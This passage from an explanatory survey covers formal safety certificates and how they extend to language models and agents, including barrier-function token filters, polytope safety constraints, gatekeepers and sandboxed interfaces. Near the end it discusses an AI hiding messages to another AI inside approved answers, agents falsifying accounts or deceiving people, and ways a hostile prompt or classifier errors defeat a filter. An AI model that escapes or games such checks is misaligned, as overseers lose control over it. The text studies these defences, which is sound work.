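An accurate explanation of a certificate also doesn't show whether the specification is right. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem for computer programs and mathematical statements. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The paper's benchmark includes 182 pairs of this general kind, in which the specification fails to capture the requirement but the proof still succeeds.

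Their tool uses one language model to translate the specification into English without seeing the original request, so the model cannot simply repeat that request. A second model compares the translation with the request. The tool's score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepts and the share of faulty ones it rejects. Across four formal languages, it scored between 88% and 93%, about 4 to 6 points more than a single model given the same hints.

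Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The tool caught 88.4% of faulty Lean specifications, down from 95.9%. That may be a bad trade for a safety specification, because a missed fault can cause an accident, while a false alarm means someone has to check the specification again.

People can also test a specification on examples. *Intent Formalization* suggests checking that a specification accepts known good behaviour and rejects known bad behaviour, which is possible before any program exists. For a barrier certificate, an engineer could list known dangerous states and confirm that each is in the unsafe set. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that shows examples of what an STL formula allows, so that writers can find where the formula differs from their intent. The tool's developers found it useful even though they have a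 background in logic.

Hurley and colleagues propose showing people edge cases, where the system barely meets its specification. A verifier could generate these automatically. For example, it might show a run in which gusts push the car to 2.9 from the middle, and a reader who sees that path might remember the lorry.

Daggitt and colleagues designed a language, Vehicle, to prevent mismatches between tools. An engineer writes the requirement on the network once, in a few lines, and Vehicle translates it into a training loss, queries for a network verifier, and a definition that any of four proof assistants can use. In earlier work of this kind, researchers connected the network proof to the rest on paper. Using Vehicle and Rocq, the team proved that, in a continuous-time model, a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. Sharing one specification prevents the tools from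 proving things about different requirements, but a person still has to decide whether, for example, a wind shift of 1 is a realistic limit.

### How slack buys tolerance to model error

Slack can help with only one of the three failures at the start of this section, a wrong model, since no margin in the equations accounts for a forgotten lorry. In the car example, the network's correction may be off by up to 1.25. If the verifier can lower that bound to 0.75, the sum in the certificate stays below 1.5, and the car can withstand wind shifts of 1.5 instead of 1.

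Preciado derives a general rule of this kind for contraction metrics. Suppose the contraction condition holds with slack η, and the true dynamics differ from the model by an error term. Let δ₀ bound the size of this term and δ₁ bound how fast it changes with the state. The metric remains valid for the true system if

μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁ < η,

where μ₁ bounds how fast the metric changes with the state and b bounds its largest eigenvalue.

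One of his trained polynomial metrics has η = 0.0386, b ≤ 5.94 and μ₁ ≤ 1.87. He added the error term 0.25·(x₂², x₁x₂), scaled by δ, to the model. On the certified square, δ₀ = 1.42δ and δ₁ = 1.23δ, so the rule becomes roughly 17.3δ < 0.0386, and the certified budget is δ < 0.00224. At that scale the error is at most about 0.003, while the system's own speed reaches 6.3.

The real tolerance may be much larger. At four times the budget, the contraction condition still held at every state Preciado sampled. He attributes the gap to the norm-based bound, which is conservative because it is calculated as if every part of the error did as much harm as its size allows. He also notes that the samples don't prove anything beyond the budget or show where the metric would fail.

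With his hand-picked metric diag(12, 1) and the largest slack available, the rule allows δ up to about 0.0028. Applying the determinant test directly to the changed equations allows about 0.011, four times as much. A practical advantage of a short certificate is that an engineer who learns of a specific model error can redo the proof by hand.

δ₀ and δ₁ are difficult to find for a real machine. A model can fit all the data closely and still have the wrong slope. An error of 0.001·sin(1000x), for example, is never larger than 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. In Preciado's example, the slope accounts for about 85% of the total on the left side of the rule. Data can't bound it without some further knowledge of the true system.

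Certificates can also be trained to have this tolerance from the start. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train neural certificates that remain valid when the dynamics change by a bounded amount. As with rounding errors in a controller, V must decrease by a large enough margin to absorb the change, and a Lipschitz bound on V gives a sufficient margin. During training, they therefore penalise certificates that vary too sharply and search for perturbations that invalidate them.

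On an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional docking task, the certified tolerance was up to 4.6 times that of the baseline, and the success rate under strong perturbations was up to 2.4 times as high. These are the best results from two small problems, and someone still has to choose a bound that perturbations on the real machine will not exceed.

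## Do these lessons carry over to language models and other general AI systems?

Every proof so far has needed a state that someone can measure, a rule for how that state changes, and a set of unsafe states that someone can write down. A language model has at least the first two. Its state is the text so far, which anyone can read exactly. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one and appends it. Anyone with the model's weights knows this rule exactly, whereas engineers know a drone's equations only approximately.

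Language models lack a usable unsafe set. Nobody has a formula for harmful text, and the same sentence about a medicine's dose can be safe for an adult and deadly for a child. The rule is also hard to work with, because certificates for drones rely on nearby states behaving alike, but adding the word "not" to a text can reverse its meaning. Even small language models have billions of parameters, whereas the neural certificate for a pendulum had about 450.

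A software agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and uses websites, lacks more.

| | Drone | Language model writing text | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | position, angles and speeds | the text so far | also files, websites and people, mostly out of view |
| Rule for change | equations of motion | the network and the choice of token | unknown wherever other people and software respond |
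| Unsafe set | a formula | no formula for most harms | a formula for some harms, such as a deleted file |

### A proposal to supply the missing parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building components that general AI systems lack. A world model would describe how an AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. A verifier would prove that an output meets the specification, or bound the probability that it does not. The AI could remain a black box, because only outputs that pass the verifier would reach the world.

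Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing, which can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous systems to carry the same burden of proof as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants.

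"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. A sound neural certificate would reach level 9, which requires a true upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read, like the pendulum's quadratic. The paper considers level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

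The specification is harder to write. A formal definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but that would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

Errors in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 0.999 if ε is one in a million, but only 0.37 if ε is one in a thousand.

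Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This shows that such a model could exist inside an AI, but people also need to be able to inspect it, and the argument doesn't show that they could.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved the program free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

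He also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the safe side. To rule out infection, one could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities. The test covers only infection, but Dickson also worries about sequences that someone inserts into human cells by gene editing.

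Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, asks for less in a comment on Ammann's post. He wants DNA synthesis machines that make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof for such a machine needs no biology, but the machine won't make any harmless sequence missing from the list. As with certificate classes, the easiest version to check is also the most conservative.

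In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools, and that treating its rounded arithmetic as exact makes any conclusion irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees about the weights but replies that the guarantees concern the world model, not the large AI model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world.

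The two sides are closer on chatbots. Ammann considers natural language too open a domain for formal safety specifications and recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. A critic replied below the post that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but current general AI to argue that it is necessary. This criticism of the broad claim seems fair, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about power grids.

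Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is, and a monitor can detect when observations stop fitting that model. The same critic thinks a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he expected no comparable help with modelling and specification before superintelligence. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs, but this does not settle his doubts about modelling and specification.

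His last objection is that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system described in a proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, backed by tamper-resistant hardware. People then have to trust the hardware too.

### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a verifying "gatekeeper". He hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper.

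ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team that, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, was to receive £18 million to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help.

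ARIA then cancelled the second round of its applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes as falsified. The revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now funds open-source tools that many AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

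These reasons do not include a failure of verification. But no one has yet demonstrated the central claim, that a gatekeeper can make a powerful general AI safe to use. The projects that ARIA had already funded in physical industries continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains work.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software comes close to meeting the assumptions of control theory. A program's code is an exact rule for how its state changes, and engineers can often write down what must never happen, such as a login without a password. In an earlier US defence programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert teams, even on a helicopter with people on board. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware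 they run on.

Ammann's plan also includes certificates like those in the earlier sections. AI would do the hard work of finding a Lyapunov function or a barrier, and a small trusted checker would test it. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

### Barriers that filter text

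In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) apply barrier functions directly to a language model by adding a filter between the model and the choice of the next token. The filter works without retraining the model or accessing its parameters. They aimed to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write only positive text.

The barrier comes from a smaller network that classifies text as negative, neutral or positive. For a text x, let

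h(x) = positive score − the larger of the other two scores.

Here h is positive for desirable text, the opposite of the sign convention used for B. The filter permits a token t only if

h(x with t added) ≥ γ·h(x),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h is 0.6 and γ is 0.7, so the new score must be at least 0.42. The filter permits a token that lowers the score to 0.5 and blocks one that lowers it to 0.3, although a text with a score of 0.3 still counts as positive. With γ = 0, the filter is a simple blacklist that blocks a token only when the text would stop being positive.

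The filter sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and scales up the rest. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the filter blocks the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. A later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), proves that this is the smallest change that satisfies the rule in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

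The safety proof takes one line. If h starts at or above zero and each step keeps at least a fraction γ of its value, h never becomes negative. The filter checks this inequality for the actual text at every step, so nobody has to check it over all possible texts in advance. That advance check takes most of the computation in verifying neural certificates, but avoiding it adds computation each time the model runs. The filter tries tokens in order of probability until K of them pass. With K = 30, a 200-token answer needs at least 6,000 runs of the classifier.

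The proof has three gaps:

- It concerns the classifier's score, not the text. If the classifier mistakes an insult for praise, the filter lets it through.
- It assumes that the text starts out desirable. After a hostile prompt with a score of −0.5, the rule with γ = 0.7 requires only that the next score be at least −0.35.
- It assumes that a permitted token always exists. The published procedure has no rule for what to do if fewer than K tokens pass.

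Miyaoka and Inoue point out that their classifier learned from whole texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". The filter can also block a sentence that starts badly but ends well. Their remedy is to generate several tokens at a time and test only the result, so the text in between can be undesirable.

Miyaoka and Inoue report that the barrier completed the task with fewer interventions. This result was measured on one task and is separate from the proof. In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka have since used the same filter to keep a model on topic.

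### Stronger theorems about simpler models

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* deals with the third gap by replacing the language model with a continuous-time version, in which tokens are vectors that change smoothly. In this version, any function that meets mild conditions is a valid barrier, even if the filter controls only the first token. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a result of this kind for toxicity classifiers that holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. A safe correction therefore exists in the idealised model. With real tokens, the filter has to choose from a finite list, so the theorem does not carry over automatically.

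Another weakness is that an ordinary barrier lets the margin shrink. Under Miyaoka and Inoue's rule with γ = 0.7, a score of 0.6 can fall to 0.017 in ten steps. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of barrier to keep the system at a fixed distance from the toxicity threshold. The paper proves, again for a continuous-time model, that the system never violates this margin if it starts from a suitable state. It also derives a limit on disturbances, much like Preciado's budget for errors in a contraction metric, and shows that the guarantee weakens only gradually below that limit. Both results depend on conditions on the model and the classifier that someone has to certify separately.

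*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the barrier not to the text but to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes to produce each token. It treats them as the state of a system and uses learned safety classifiers as barriers to steer them.

Barriers that look only one step ahead may act too late. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) criticises earlier methods for giving no early warning, and uses the model's internal states to detect when a text is heading toward unsafe content. *RBCBF* (2026) treats a harmful answer as the result of risk that builds up during generation, and combines a barrier with backtracking to an earlier point in the text.

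*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents what it claims is the first method to guarantee safe outputs with probability one. As with the barriers, the guarantee applies only to what the method can measure as safe.

### A polytope in the model's representations

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use an even simpler class of functions. They take a list of features f from inside the model and learn K linear inequalities

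φᵢ·f ≤ ξᵢ, for i = 1 to K.

Each inequality describes one side of a flat boundary, and the region that satisfies all of them is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Text counts as safe if its features lie inside the polytope. If they don't, the method can steer them back inside without changing the model's weights.

Checking a text is fast because, with 4,096 features and 30 inequalities, it takes only about 123,000 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs billions for each token. The polytope is also partly interpretable, since different faces detect different kinds of unsafe content.

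The language model's polytope resembles the polygonal certificates for switched systems, but those came with a proof that no trajectory leaves the polygon, which tested the velocity at every corner. Nobody has a comparable test for the language model's features, and even a box in 4,096 dimensions has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, too many to check. The polytope is therefore only a classifier. Its success rates can show how well it worked on the texts researchers tried, but they don't bound what happens on other texts.

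A follow-up paper, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), examines whether flat boundaries are the best choice. Its features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. The learned boundaries settled into two planes. The paper presents this result as suggestive evidence that simple linear boundaries are enough for this classification task. If so, a richer class of functions would add little, and the method is limited by how well the labelled examples capture what people mean by unsafe.

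### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

An alternative to filtering a network is to try to explain how it works and use the explanation in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) did this for very small, one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list. The goal was to prove a lower bound on their accuracy.

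The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible list. There are about 17 million (64⁴) lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, and about 10¹⁸ lists of ten.

Now suppose we know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Roughly speaking, a proof can then check for each pair of numbers that the larger one gets more attention, and check the copying separately. The first check takes at most 64² = 4,096 comparisons, however long the list is. But the network also attends slightly to the other numbers, and a proof that doesn't track their effects in detail has to assume that they interfere in the worst possible way. The shorter proof may therefore give a weaker bound.

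Gross and colleagues found that their proofs became more efficient as they built in more understanding of the network. The tightness of the bound also helped them judge an explanation, since a loose bound can mean that the explanation misses part of what the network does. They call the evidence preliminary, and could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents the method as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanisms.

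The main obstacle was small errors without any known structure. If 100 independent errors of 0.01 are each equally likely to be positive or negative, they usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the proof fails even though the network is almost always correct. Bound propagation is loose in deep networks for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees that cover the typical case but not the worst case.

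Code can replace some tiny networks altogether. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which a program extracts a network's learned method for adding numbers and writes it as Python code. His team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

Neither result shows that such proofs can scale to large models. Gross and colleagues leave more complex tasks and larger networks with additional types of layers to future work.

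### Certifying the fallback instead of the model

A large model doesn't need its own certificate if a simpler system can always take over safely. Ammann describes a design with a powerful but unverified controller, a simple backup controller, and a switch between them. The switch lets the powerful controller act only if the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards.

Suppose a language model drives a car at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision if

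B = v² − 10d ≤ 0.

While the car brakes, v² and 10d both fall at the rate 10v, so B stays constant. At the obstacle, d is zero, so B is positive unless the car has stopped. B is therefore a barrier certificate for the braking car, simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the model outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared for the next half second. The speed would rise to 21.5 metres per second and the car would cover about 10.4 metres. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, B would be about 462 − 496 = −34 after that half second, so the switch allows the acceleration. If the obstacle is 45 metres away, B would be about +116, so the switch brakes immediately, while the current value of B is still −50.

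This check takes a few multiplications, however large the network that outputs the acceleration, but it depends on the brakes, the road and a sensor that detects the obstacle. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a less intrusive version, a filter that changes the model's command as little as needed to satisfy the barrier condition before the command reaches the motors.

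The backup must be safe from every state in which it may have to take over. A chatbot can usually just stop writing. But as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, switching off a car's controller on the road is dangerous, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

### Certifying a narrow interface

Software agents have no equation of motion, but they act through tools, and a tool can be small enough to verify. For example, a program can sit between an agent and a computer's files and let the agent write only in one folder. The specification is that no file outside the folder changes. The proof treats the agent as an adversary that may send any command, so it also covers future agents.

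Quadratic constraints for neural controllers rely on the same idea, since they replace a network with everything it might do. That replacement often made the proof fail. The proof is easy for an agent confined to a folder, but the agent also can't make useful changes outside it. The engineer still has to get the details right, such as making sure the program blocks paths that lead out of the folder through a link.

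An AI can also leak information through an approved answer, for instance by hiding a message to another AI in it. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice between them can carry ten bits. A computer program of ordinary length has far more acceptable versions than that.

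An interface proof doesn't cover harm done by permitted actions. If the folder contains a company's accounts, the agent can falsify them, and if it is allowed to send emails, it can deceive people. The proof also doesn't limit what others build around the same model. Hatfield-Dodds notes that a system that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone asks it what to do next and runs the answers in a loop. Whoever adds that loop creates a new interface, which needs its own specification and proof.
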